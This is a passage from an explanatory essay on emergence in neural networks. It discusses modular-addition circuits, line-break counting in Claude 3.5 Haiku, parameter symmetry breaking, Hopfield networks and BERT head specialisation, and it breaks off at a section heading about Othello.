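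Scaling laws predict the loss of networks that haven't been trained yet, and engineers use them to plan training runs. But researchers found these laws by training many networks and fitting a line to the results, much as Kepler found his laws from records of the planets. Simon and colleagues say that no existing theory can reliably predict the exponent α in advance, from the data and the architecture, across realistic settings. A scaling law also predicts only the average loss over all tokens. Two networks could have the same loss while one was better at arithmetic and the other at French, so we can't tell from a predicted loss which abilities a network will have.

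### A network that adds on a circle

Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. Three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 modulo 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to do this modulo 113. The transformer reads two numbers and an equals sign, then gives a probability to each possible next token. It was trained only to predict the next token.

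There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, and the network trained on 30 per cent of them. It soon got every training question right and nearly all the others wrong, which means it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to answer almost all the unseen questions correctly too, a late improvement that researchers call *grokking*. The architecture, objective and training data did not change, so the description "just a next-token predictor" was as true of the network when it had only memorised its examples as when it could add.

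Nanda and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the network does it. It turns each number a into positions on several circles,

(cos(wₖa), sin(wₖa)), with wₖ = 2πk/113

For each k, the number a sits k × a steps around a circle of 113 steps. The network relied mainly on five values of k: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. It then combines the two numbers as in the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

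with a similar identity for the sine. Finally it gives each candidate answer c a logit that is approximately a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five values of k. When c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1.

Take 50 + 100, which is 37 modulo 113. If the five cosines count equally, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | Score using k = 14 only | Score using all five |
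|---|---|---|
| 37 (correct) | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |

One circle barely separates 37 from 45, because the eight steps of 14 between them come to 112, almost a full turn. The other circles place the two numbers farther apart, so the circles together separate them clearly.

The formula has five frequencies and five coefficients, but it accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the logits of a network with more than 200,000 weights. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's logits with the formula's, the loss on unseen questions fell from 2.4×10⁻⁷ to 4.7×10⁻⁸. Removing the five key frequencies from the network reduced its performance to chance, but removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. The formula has far fewer variables than the network, and it predicts which changes will break the network and which won't.

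This example also answers the objection that we could find out what a network learned by running it. We could test the finished network on all 12,769 possible questions, but a table of memorised sums would give the same answers. We can tell that the network uses circles only by examining its weights, and only if we think to look for circles.

Nanda and colleagues found that the network's sudden improvement had built up gradually inside it. When they restricted the network to the key frequencies, its performance improved steadily before performance on unseen questions jumped. The jump came when *weight decay*, a part of training that constantly shrinks the weights, removed what was left of the memorised answers. Someone who knew about the circles could have seen the jump coming, though it could not be predicted from the network's answers alone.

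### The argument over what the network learned

One might expect the matter to end there, with a tiny network whose every weight is available. Instead, researchers disagreed about it for years. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named Nanda's method the Clock and found that small changes to the network's design or starting weights can lead to a different one, which they named the Pizza. A Pizza network averages the positions of the two numbers instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, at

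cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The second factor points in a direction that depends on the sum, which the network needs. The first factor shrinks the result when the two numbers are far apart on the circle. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the exact centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, which have a different sum, so one circle isn't enough to distinguish the two pairs.

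Zhong and colleagues tested this on networks trained to add modulo 59. In a network without adjustable attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits from a single circle, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. That network was 32.8 per cent accurate with one circle and 91.4 per cent accurate with three, because the circles compensate for one another's failures. A network with ordinary attention appeared to use the Clock formula, and its score for the right answer hardly depended on how far apart the two numbers were.

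In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that both are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. Several numbers between 0 and 90 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and several leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. Since 113 is prime, it has no smaller factors to use as divisors. But each circle still narrows the answer to a group of numbers that lie close together on it, such as 37 and 45 when k is 14, and the network outputs the number that is in every group. McCracken and colleagues compare the variants to programs that run the same search but store the data differently.

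Their account also leads to a prediction. Assume that each unit in the network follows a wave of a single frequency. If m frequencies are chosen at random and

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

then, with probability at least ρ, the right answer modulo n beats every wrong one by more than δm. For n = 113, an even chance of a lead of 0.1 per frequency takes four frequencies, and for n = 1,000,000 it takes twelve. McCracken and colleagues trained networks with many different values of n and found that the number of frequencies does grow with the logarithm of n.

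Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and studied all the units of one frequency together. In both the supposed Clock network and the Pizza network, the numbers feeding into those units formed a flat disc. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice". Researchers still accept the five circles in Nanda's network but disagree about how the middle of the network combines them. Having all the weights didn't settle the disagreement, because researchers first had to decide which quantities to compare.

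The theory of how training produces these circles came later still. In a general pattern called *neural collapse*, a network that sorts inputs into classes tends, by the end of training, to place the classes as far apart as possible, at the corners of a regular shape. Three corners make a triangle, which needs two dimensions, and four make a tetrahedron, which needs three, so 113 possible answers would need 112. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that networks trained on modular addition instead settle into a two-dimensional circle, which "sharply contradicts" that prediction.

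*Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) stated that the circles still lacked a precise theoretical explanation, and offered one for a simplified two-layer network that squares its inputs. The network's units formed groups by frequency, as the derivation predicted. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives equations for how these frequencies change during training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) approximates the slopes that drive learning and compares them with the real ones, but the approximation requires small weights.

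So the circles probably do follow from the equations, and this case does not support strong emergence. But researchers found the circles in a trained network before deriving them, even though they had the equations from the start. Superconductivity was also discovered before it was derived.

### How Claude decides where a line ends

Modular addition is a toy problem, so a sceptic could doubt that anything similar happens in a real language model. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied a model in use, Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights they could read because they work at Anthropic, which made it. They chose a task that is plainly next-token prediction. In text with a fixed line width, such as old emails, the model has to predict when the next token will be a line break.

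People can see when they are running out of room on a line, but the model receives only a list of token numbers. In one test, lines were at most 50 characters long and the last one was "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so " aluminum" would bring it to 51, and the model correctly started a new line. When the atomic number was 50, the next word was "tin", which fits, and the model wrote it on the same line. To do this, the model has to count the characters so far, work out the width from earlier lines, subtract, and compare the result with the length of a word it hasn't written yet.

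Gurnee and colleagues found that the model stores the character count as a position along a curve. The curve twists through six dimensions, which capture 95 per cent of the variation between the model's average internal states for counts from 1 to 150. A straight line would crowd the 150 positions together, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions.

The curve also makes the subtraction possible. In a two-dimensional simplification, put the count i at angle iθ on a circle and the line width k at angle kθ. Multiplying the two positions entry by entry and adding, as an attention head does, gives cos((k − i)θ). If the head first rotates the count by mθ, it gives

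cos((k − i − m)θ)

which is largest when exactly m characters remain. Attention heads in the model perform this kind of twist on the real curve. One head alone would confuse 5 remaining characters with 17, so the model uses several, each with a different offset. It then represents the space remaining and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular directions, so that a flat boundary separates "fits" from "doesn't fit". When the researchers used such a boundary to compare a place where the line should break with one where it shouldn't, it ranked the two correctly 91 per cent of the time.

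They also tested the account by interfering with the model. Deleting the six dimensions hurt its predictions mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the stored count with the average representation of a different count changed whether the model started a new line. They found sequences of characters that disrupt the counting, which they compare to visual illusions.

The researchers made little progress at first because they looked inside the model for the quantities they expected, which turned out not to be the ones it represents cleanly. They got further after learning what to look for from another method, which traces how internal features influence one another. They had the equations and all the weights from the start, but not the right variables.

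Scott Alexander cites this study in his Astral Codex Ten essay against the claim that AI is "just a next-token predictor". Training rewarded the model for predicting line breaks, but the objective didn't specify a curve in six dimensions or attention heads that rotate it. He compares this to evolution, which shaped people to survive and reproduce, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about either.

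The comparison is fair as far as mechanism goes, but the study is about a modest skill. Gurnee and colleagues say that even tiny models can break lines correctly, so a sceptic could accept every detail and still doubt that Claude can reason. They also admit that their geometric approach takes researchers a lot of time and suits quantities that are already known, like a character count, much better than concepts that are hard to quantify. *Large Language Models and Emergence* is more pessimistic about such findings. It quotes Anthropic's researchers on the "massive complexity" behind a model's responses even in simple contexts, and compares the models' workings to a Rube Goldberg machine, which is needlessly complicated.

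If that is right, many of a model's abilities may have no short description. We could then predict them only by doing the run, and the word "just" would be even less useful for working out what the model can't do.

### Whether there will be a theory

Simon and colleagues are among the optimists who expect a theory that starts from the equations of training and predicts measurable quantities. They call it *learning mechanics*. They reply to the complaint that people have tried for decades by arguing that large networks are recent and have given theorists new regularities to explain, and that other sciences also took decades. They also think that even if AI understands itself before we do, people will still have to oversee AI systems and will need a theory they can follow.

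They concede more to the objection that existing theories deal with objects far simpler than language models. They expect it will take considerable time to build up to language models, and in the near future they hope for "local theories" of particular parts, such as the rule for adjusting the step size. They also don't want a theory of everything about a network, because, like a map as detailed as the world, it would be as big as the thing it describes.

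Another objection is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters, and a theory of weights is too fine-grained to describe it. Simon and colleagues reply by dividing the subject into levels, much as Anderson did with the sciences. They compare learning mechanics to physics and *mechanistic interpretability*, the kind of work that found the circles and the line-break curve, to biology. They compare the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, which they place farthest from the physics. They say learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

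They end with ten open problems that they expect a theory to solve within a decade, including predicting the exponents of scaling laws and precisely defining the features that networks learn. The list doesn't include forecasting which abilities a large language model will have.

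## Symmetries of a neural network's weights and how training breaks them

Anderson used broken symmetry to explain how large collections of particles come to differ from small ones. Broken symmetry also occurs in neural networks, where the simplest symmetry that can break is the swapping of two hidden units. A *hidden unit* is one number in the output of a layer inside the network, together with the weights that feed into it and those that carry it to the next layer.

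### Changes to the weights that leave the function alone

This small network has one input, two hidden units and one output:

f(x) = v₁ tanh(w₁x) + v₂ tanh(w₂x)

Tanh maps any number to one between −1 and 1, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Swapping the two units, along with their weights, only reorders the two terms of the sum. Changing the sign of both v₁ and w₁ also leaves the sum the same, because the two minus signs cancel. Both changes are *parameter symmetries*, which *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (Lim, Putterman et al., 2024) defines as changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input, whatever the weights were before.

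| Kind | What changes | Why the function stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Two hidden units trade places | Numbers add up to the same total in any order |
| Sign flip | All the weights into and out of a tanh unit change sign | tanh(−z) = −tanh(z) |
| Rescaling | The weights into a max(0, z) unit double and the weights out of it halve | max(0, 2z) = 2 max(0, z) |
| Rotation | The lists Qx and Kx in an attention head turn through the same angle | Their dot product depends only on their lengths and the angle between them |

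The loss depends on the weights only through the function the network computes, so any change to the weights that leaves the function the same also leaves the loss the same. These symmetries hold for any training data, unlike symmetries of the data, such as the fact that a mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes that symmetries of the data have long been central to network design, while those of the weights have only recently begun to get sustained attention.

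*Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution* (2011) counts 2ᴺ equivalent networks from sign flips alone in a layer of N units. The units can also be put in N! different orders, so the total is 2ᴺ × N!. The two-unit network therefore has 8 versions that behave identically, and a layer of 64 tanh units has about 2×10¹⁰⁸.

A rescaling symmetry also restricts how training can move the weights. Suppose the loss depends on two weights, v and w, only through their product p = vw, and let L′ be the slope of the loss with respect to p. Under very small training steps, v changes at the rate −wL′ and w at the rate −vL′. Then v² and w² both change at the rate −2vwL′, so v² − w² stays constant. That is why the two weights a and b in the deep linear network stay equal if they start equal.

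### Two identical units

Give all four weights in the small network the value 0.5 and train it on a single example, with input 1 and target 1. Let the loss be half the squared error and the step size 0.1. Since tanh(0.5) is 0.462, the network outputs 0.5 × 0.462 + 0.5 × 0.462 = 0.462, which is 0.538 too low. Gradient descent raises each v by

0.1 × 0.538 × 0.462 = 0.025

and each w by

0.1 × 0.538 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.462²) = 0.021

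Both units now have v ≈ 0.525 and w ≈ 0.521, so they are still identical and will receive identical updates at every later step. Yang, Poggio and colleagues (2025), in *Topological Invariance and Breakdown in Learning*, prove this for a broad class of training rules, including gradient descent on random batches of data and Adam, a popular refinement of gradient descent. Random batches don't separate the units, because both see the same batch. Only something that treats the units differently can separate them, such as dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

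The identical pair behaves as one unit with twice the outgoing weight. Suppose the network should output 1 for the input 1 and 0 for the input 2. If a single tanh unit's output is positive for the input 1, it is larger for the input 2, so the best the unit can do is get close to ½ for both. Its total loss is then about 0.25, compared with 0.5 for always outputting 0. Two different units can get both outputs almost exactly right. With v₁ = 2.80, w₁ = 2, v₂ = −3.67 and w₂ = 0.5, the outputs are 1.003 and 0.003.

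Engineers prevent the problem by starting with random weights. In the single example, if w₁ starts at 0.4 and w₂ at 0.6, with both v's again starting at 0.5, then after one step v₁ is 0.521 and v₂ is 0.529. The units' outgoing weights now differ too, and the units keep receiving different updates.

This fits the definition of spontaneous symmetry breaking. The loss, the training rule and the procedure that draws the random numbers all treat the two units alike, but the units differ in the trained network. The random start has the same role as the stray influence that tips a quantum magnet one way. The comparison is weaker for ordinary networks, whose units already differ noticeably before training, whereas a magnet cooling from a high temperature starts with no overall direction. It works best for networks whose starting weights are close to zero, because their units begin nearly identical.

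Yang and colleagues also prove a limit on how fast nearly identical units can separate. In one training step with step size η, the distance between two units' weights can grow by a factor of at most 1 + ηK, where K is roughly the sharpness of the loss. If ηK is 0.1, the distance takes at least 73 steps to grow from 0.0001 to 0.1, and at least 170 steps if it starts at 0.00000001. So a network that starts very close to the symmetric state can stay near it for a long time before any change is noticeable.

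Units can also merge, but only if the step size η is larger than 1/K. With a step size of 0.1, that means a sharpness K above 10. In many networks the sharpness climbs to about 2/η, or 20 in this case, so ordinary training often reaches the range where merging is possible. A merged pair can't separate again under these rules.

### A sharp transition with only two weights

The sharp phase transitions of a warm magnet require an infinite number of spins. A neural network can have one with two weights.

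Take the network with weights a and b in a row and the loss ½(s − ab)², and add weight decay of strength γ, which penalises large weights:

L = ½(s − ab)² + ½γ(a² + b²)

Changing the sign of both weights leaves L the same. For a given product the penalty is smallest when the two weights are the same size, so set both equal to m:

L = ½(s − m²)² + γm²

The slope of this curve is 2m(m² − s + γ). It is zero at m = 0, and also at m = ±√(s − γ) if γ is less than s. With s = 1, the lowest point is:

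| Weight decay γ | Best value of m |
|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.75 | +0.5 or −0.5 |
| 0.19 | +0.9 or −0.9 |

The formula for L is equally symmetric at every γ. Above γ = 1, the network learns nothing and stays symmetric. Below it, the symmetric state is a local maximum of L between two equally low minima, and training moves the network into one of them. Training from m = 0.001 ends at the positive minimum, and training from m = −0.001 ends at the negative one.

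This is consistent with the rule that finite magnets have no sharp transitions, because that rule is about averages over all the arrangements of a warm magnet. A network trained by gradient descent without noise is, in physicists' terms, at zero temperature. Its weights go to the bottom of one valley, and the position of the lowest point can change abruptly as γ varies, even for a smooth curve. So Anderson's claim that the infinite-size limit is essential doesn't apply to this kind of transition.

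### Matching broken symmetries to falls in the loss

A more ambitious claim is that broken symmetries explain much of how neural networks learn. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Symmetry Breaking and Restoration Determines the Hierarchical Learning in AI Systems*, make this claim in a position paper, which gathers earlier results and proposes hypotheses for others to test. Despite the confident title, the hypotheses are still unproven:

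- Learning is dominated by jumps, in which the weights go from a more symmetric state to a less symmetric one or back.
- Training settles on a degree of symmetry that matches how complicated the task is.
- Networks need parameter symmetry to learn general, abstract features of their input.

To test the first, Ziyin and colleagues measure how far the weights are from a symmetric state. Their method averages the weights over the symmetry and takes the squared distance from the actual weights to that average. For two units that could trade places, the distance is

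Δ = ½[(v₁ − v₂)² + (w₁ − w₂)²]

Δ is 0 for the identical units, 0.02 for the units that started at 0.4 and 0.6, and about 22 for the two units that solved the task with two examples. Ziyin and colleagues count a symmetry as broken when Δ passes a threshold, usually between 0.05 and 0.2. The choice of threshold is a matter of judgement, and they use 1 in one experiment.

In the main experiment, one network (the student) learned to copy the outputs of another (the teacher). Both had five layers of 64 tanh units. The student started with weights so close to zero that its units were typically about 10⁻⁴ apart, and it trained on 300 examples for 50,000 steps. The researchers ordered the 64 units of its first layer by the size of their weights and tracked the distances between the 63 neighbouring pairs. The loss stayed level for long stretches and fell rapidly in between, and the falls coincided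 well with the moments when a pair crossed the threshold. The researchers repeated the experiment with units that square their input and units that take its sine.

The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the broken symmetry caused the fall in loss. A network whose weights are all close to zero outputs values close to zero, so it can't reduce its loss until some weights grow. Once they grow, the distances between units can grow too, so the two events could coincide because both require larger weights.

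Changing the symmetry on purpose gives stronger evidence. Ziyin and colleagues trained two versions of an image classifier, ResNet18: an ordinary one and one whose parameter symmetries they had removed with small fixed random changes to the network. The ordinary network showed neural collapse, meaning that its internal representations of all the pictures in a class became nearly the same. In the altered network, the representations within a class stayed noticeably different. This suggests that the symmetry matters for neural collapse, at least in this network.

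In other experiments, students ended up more symmetric when the teacher was simpler, the inputs were weaker or the answers were noisier. This held for a simple network and for a small transformer with two attention layers. The researchers also examined two published image-recognition transformers, with 80 million and 300 million weights by their count, and found similar degrees of symmetry in the attention layers of both. They conjecture that, with weight decay, a layer can hold only a limited number of different units, however wide it is. If that is right, widening a layer eventually adds only duplicate units, unless the task or the training changes.

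Ziyin and colleagues themselves give three reasons for doubt. Most of their examples need symmetry together with something else, usually weight decay or the noise of training on random batches. Some of the same phenomena occur without symmetry. A deeper principle may also explain both cases, possibly topology, the mathematics of shape under stretching. Three of the four later studied this with Yang. They cite Anderson for the idea that different symmetries govern different scales of nature, and call it "natural to hypothesize" that symmetry gives rise to universal laws of learning too. This is an argument by analogy, and the evidence for the hypothesis has to come from experiments on networks.

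### More data instead of more parts

Physicists studied how a network's units take on different roles long before the recent interest in AI. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr (1998) analysed networks that add up their hidden units' outputs, with a student network learning from a teacher that has the same number of hidden units. When data are scarce, each student unit resembles all the teacher units equally, so the student's units are interchangeable. Past a critical amount of data, each student unit comes to resemble one teacher unit more than the others.

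For two hidden units, this specialisation grows from zero in proportion to

√(α − α_c)

where α is the amount of data relative to the size of the network and α_c is its critical value. The two-weight network gave the same square root, √(s − γ), and so did the frequency of ammonia gas under pressure. For three or more units, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr found a *first-order* transition, in which the specialisation jumps to a new value, as the density of water does when it freezes.

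The type of transition also depends on the function each unit applies to its input z. Afanah and Rosenow (2026) found in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation* that specialisation grows continuously if the units use max(0, z), whereas it jumps in the corresponding model with S-shaped units like tanh. So knowing that a network's symmetry will break isn't enough to conclude that its abilities will appear suddenly.

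*Minimal model of permutation symmetry in unsupervised learning* (2019) splits the process into finer steps for a network that learns without labels from data generated by two hidden patterns. With too little data, the network guesses at random. With more, its two units learn the same thing. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026), which studies similar networks, describes this as learning only what the two patterns have in common. With still more data, the units become different from each other, and finally each one matches one of the patterns. The more alike the patterns are, the harder they are to learn accurately.

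In these models, "more" means more training examples, whereas Anderson meant more particles, in systems that didn't learn. A quantitative change still produces a qualitative one in the models, and the theory predicts where this happens. The networks are small and idealised, though, and the theory works in the limit of infinitely many weights.

### Hopfield's memory network and spin glasses

The connection between neural networks and magnets goes back to John Hopfield, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton. He reasoned much as Anderson did. According to Physics Today, he argued that many large-scale properties don't depend on small-scale details. For example, every material conducts sound, however its atoms interact, and studying the forces among three or four atoms reveals little about how sound arises. In 1982 he applied this idea to the brain and described a simple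 network that works as a memory.

Each unit in Hopfield's network is either +1 or −1, like a spin. To store a pattern, you set the weight between two units to +1 if they have the same sign in the pattern and −1 if they have opposite signs. For several patterns, you add up the weights. The units then take turns adopting the sign of their total input, which never raises the energy

E = −½ Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

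where Jᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j, and sᵢ is the state of unit i. Suppose that the stored pattern is (+, +, −, −) and you start the network at (+, +, −, +). The last unit receives −1 from each of the other three, a total of −3, so it switches to − and the pattern is complete.

Reversing every unit leaves the energy the same, so the network has also stored (−, −, +, +). It settles into one pattern or the other depending on where it starts. Settling breaks the symmetry of the units' activity while the weights stay fixed, whereas training breaks the symmetry of the weights.

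Storing many patterns causes conflicts, because different patterns call for different values of the same weights. The same kind of conflict occurs in a *spin glass*, a magnetic material in which some pairs of spins have lower energy when they agree and others when they disagree, with no regular pattern. For example, no arrangement of three spins can make the first agree with the second, the second agree with the third, and the first disagree with the third. A large spin glass therefore has a great many different low-energy arrangements and no simple order.

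In 1985 the physicists Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky used the theory of spin glasses to calculate how many random patterns a Hopfield network can store. Recall works until the number of patterns reaches about 0.14 times the number of units, or about 140 patterns for a network of 1,000 units, and then it fails abruptly. This is close to what Anderson meant, because the rule for storing one pattern includes no limit, but the ratio of patterns to units predicts when a large network will stop working.

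Anderson had helped create that theory. In his columns on spin glasses for Physics Today between 1988 and 1990, he included neural networks among the subjects its ideas had spread to. Hopfield's network shows how such ideas can transfer. It is less informative about modern networks because a formula sets its weights directly, with no training to reduce a loss.

In a restricted Boltzmann machine, one group of on/off units represents the data and connects to a second, hidden group. Toledo-Marin, Maiti and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Energy Landscape of RBMs*, trained such machines on images of handwritten digits, with between 500 and 3,000 hidden units. The random starting weights favour no direction, so they have a rotational symmetry, which training breaks. The digits influence which directions the weights come to favour, so the symmetry breaking is only partly spontaneous.

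### Bar-Ilan University's "More is different" study

Ido Kanter's *More is different in AI* (2026), published in *Physica A*, applies Anderson's phrase to AI. Bar-Ilan University's announcement of the research, *What Can Physics Teach Us About AI?* (2026), describes how units in a language model specialise as they learn, so that the model is powerful "not only because it is bigger, but because its parts function differently".

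Kanter argues that magnets and AI models both undergo spontaneous symmetry breaking, but differ in how much information their parts contain. In an ordinary magnet, observing one spin over time is enough to tell which way the whole magnet points. In a spin glass, observing even many spins reveals nothing about the state of the whole. Observing more spins adds no information in either case, which he calls "more is the same". In an AI model, each unit has some information about the task, and the amount of information grows with the number of units, which he calls "more is different".

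Kanter uses "more" for the number of parts someone observes, whereas Anderson uses it for the number of parts in the system. A magnet is "more of the same" in Kanter's sense because its symmetry has broken, and symmetry breaking was one of Anderson's main examples of how more is different. The paper is therefore not evidence against Anderson's view of physics, despite its subtitle, *More is the same in physics*.

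Kanter's group reports experiments of this kind in Rosner, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Single-Nodal Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in NLP Models*. They trained BERT-6, a small six-layer language model, on 90,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. BERT models learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a text, which is not quite next-token prediction. Each layer has 12 attention heads, and each head produces 64 numbers per token, which the researchers call nodes.

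The researchers froze the model up to the attention heads of its last layer and trained a classifier to name the missing token from all 768 outputs of those heads. Then they silenced all but some of the outputs and counted how many different tokens the classifier still got right at least once:

| Heads left on | Tokens recognised | Average accuracy on those tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,507 | 0.043 |
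| 2 | 9,867 | 0.093 |
| 4 | 18,061 | 0.209 |
| 12 | 23,188 | 0.365 |

Two heads together recognised more than twice as many tokens as one, and did so more accurately, which supports the claim that the heads cooperate. Nobody assigned tokens to particular heads, and the researchers attribute the division of tokens to the random starting weights. They add that if all 12 heads started out identical and training involved no randomness, the heads would stay identical and the model would learn almost nothing. The reasoning is the same as in the two-unit example.

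The evidence that each head has its own job is weaker. Tested one at a time, the heads each recognised about 3,507 tokens and between them covered 13,243 different ones, so each of those was recognised by about three heads on average. The number of tokens recognised also hardly changed when the researchers picked 64 outputs at random from all the heads instead of keeping 64 from a single head. It should change if the heads divide the vocabulary cleanly among themselves.

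The university's announcement highlights the result for single nodes, which is also more modest than it sounds. With one node left on, the classifier recognised 3.7 tokens on average and had an accuracy of 0.405 on them, compared with 0.27 for guessing among them. But it gave one of those few tokens as its answer for nearly every blank in the text, so its answers were right only about 3 per cent of the time. The accuracy fell as the researchers left more nodes on, up to about 12, then rose. They found a similar pattern in a task with 64 possible labels, where a single node recognised about 4.5 labels.

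Rosner and colleagues say that the results come from one architecture, a small training set and one classification task, and that others need to check them with more computing power.

An earlier paper from the group, *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning* (2025), uses "symmetry" more loosely. It reports that training "breaks the local symmetry among tokens" by grouping tokens with similar meanings. When the model fills a blank wrongly, its answer is often close in meaning to the right one, although the objective rewards only the exact token. This is useful evidence against calling AI "just" next-token prediction. But words aren't interchangeable to begin with, since swapping "cat" and "of" in a text changes the text. The data already distinguish the tokens, so the symmetry among tokens isn't a parameter symmetry that breaks by itself.

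### Which unit takes which role

No test of a network's inputs and outputs can detect a swap of two hidden units. The same is true of a switch between the two valleys in the two-weight network, since m = 0.5 and m = −0.5 both give the product 0.25. In contrast, reversing a magnet turns a nearby compass, and replacing left-handed sugar with right-handed sugar affects an organism that can digest only one of them.

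So breaking permutation symmetry changes what a network can do only by making its units different from one another. It doesn't matter which unit takes which role. The small network couldn't get both answers right with identical units, but it could with different ones, in either order.

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) states that a given layer often learns essentially the same set of features in every training run, and that the runs differ mainly in which unit has which feature. The random starting weights determine this assignment.

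The difference doesn't show in the outputs, but it becomes obvious if you average the weights of two networks. Take the two-unit network that got its answers right, and a copy with its units swapped. Both output almost exactly the right answers, 1 and 0. Averaging their weights gives two identical units with v = −0.435 and w = 1.25, and the outputs become −0.74 and −0.86, which are further from the right answers than if the network always answered 0. Researchers therefore often match up the units of separately trained networks before merging them.

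Engineers can also break the symmetry explicitly from the start, by fixing some weights at random values that differ from unit to unit. If this works, every run assigns the same features to the same units. But Bürgin and colleagues show that it can fail even when swapping units is no longer an exact symmetry. Real inputs are highly redundant, so a unit that receives no input from one pixel may be able to recover its value from nearby pixels, and the units then remain interchangeable in practice. They therefore say that symmetry breaking comes in degrees, which depend on the data as well as the architecture.

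Broken permutation symmetry can explain why training produces a layer of different units, but the features those units learn depend on the data. This symmetry is the same in a network that learns modular addition as in one that learns French.

### What is known for large language models

Large language models have parameter symmetries, which follow from their formulas. Reordering the hidden units or attention heads within a layer does not change the model's output, as long as the connected weights are reordered to match. The 12 heads in one layer of BERT-6, for example, can be arranged in 479,001,600 different orders. Training starts from random weights, so the units end up different from one another.

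It is much less certain whether symmetry breaking explains what a large language model learns, or when. Ziyin and colleagues experimented on small networks, image classifiers and image transformers. They cite studies that found neural collapse in large language models, but they removed the symmetries only from an image classifier. Rosner and colleagues used a six-layer model and a small part of Wikipedia. *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2026) derives known facts about the curvature of the loss from exact symmetries and how they break, but it gives a detailed analysis only for simpler networks and a sketch of how to extend it to transformers.

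A convincing test would train language models of increasing size with and without these symmetries, and check whether a particular ability appears when a particular symmetry breaks. It would also need a way to detect when the symmetry breaks that doesn't simply track the growth of the weights. The line-break study of Claude 3.5 Haiku provides part of what is needed, because it identifies attention heads that take different offsets in the same calculation. But it examined the finished model, so it can't show when those heads became different or whether the model's predictions improved then.

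## Order from training data compared with order that arises by itself

A network's random starting weights determine which unit takes which role, but the features it learns come from the training data. A crystal has nothing that corresponds to training data. Its regular pattern arises from identical atoms attracting and repelling one another, without anyone aiming for it. Someone who says that a language model "only reflects its data" can therefore accept Anderson's account of crystals and still deny that it applies to the model.

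### Knowledge out and knowledge in

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell distinguish *knowledge-out* from *knowledge-in* emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, complicated behaviour comes from many simple parts following simple rules. For example, when enough silicon and oxygen atoms bond under high pressure, they form quartz, which is piezoelectric, meaning that it produces a voltage when squeezed. Nobody designed, selected or trained the atoms to do this. In knowledge-in emergence, a system takes in facts and rules from a complicated environment, as organisms, brains, economies and language models do.

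A crystal could be said to have an objective too, since it settles into a state of low energy much as a network settles into a state of low loss. But the loss contains far more information than the energy. The energy of a row of atoms joined by springs is given by a short formula with one adjustable number, the stiffness of the springs. The loss of a language model has a term for every token in its training text, so a different text has a different lowest point.

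Systems that take knowledge in can still show emergence. The Krakauers and Mitchell list bird flocks, Hopfield's memory network, and insect colonies that find food by leaving chemical trails. In each case, many small interactions produce a large-scale pattern that has its own simpler description. But they add that the large-scale behaviour alone doesn't establish emergence in any of these cases, and that someone also has to show how it arises from the parts.

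They apply the same standard to language models. A surprising test score isn't enough, even if it appears suddenly. A half-written computer program may fail every test until the programmer adds the last loop and then pass them all, and nobody would call that emergence. What they require is a small set of variables inside the network that explains the ability and makes the individual weights unnecessary for predicting it. They give five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

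| Condition | What it means |
|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more parts produces a new internal organisation with a simpler description |
| Criticality | The organisation changes rapidly as some quantity varies, as in a phase transition |
| Compression | The system stores a shortened version of its information and works with that |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new "alphabet" of elements for encoding regularities |
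| Generalisation | Abilities from one task help with different tasks |

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt this standard in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They ask whether a simple internal mechanism accompanies an ability, whether changing that mechanism changes the behaviour, and whether the mechanism makes the weights unnecessary. An earlier list named 137 emergent abilities of language models, and they say that researchers haven't tested most of these in this way. Anthropic's study of line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku answers the first two questions well, but for a modest skill.

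### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

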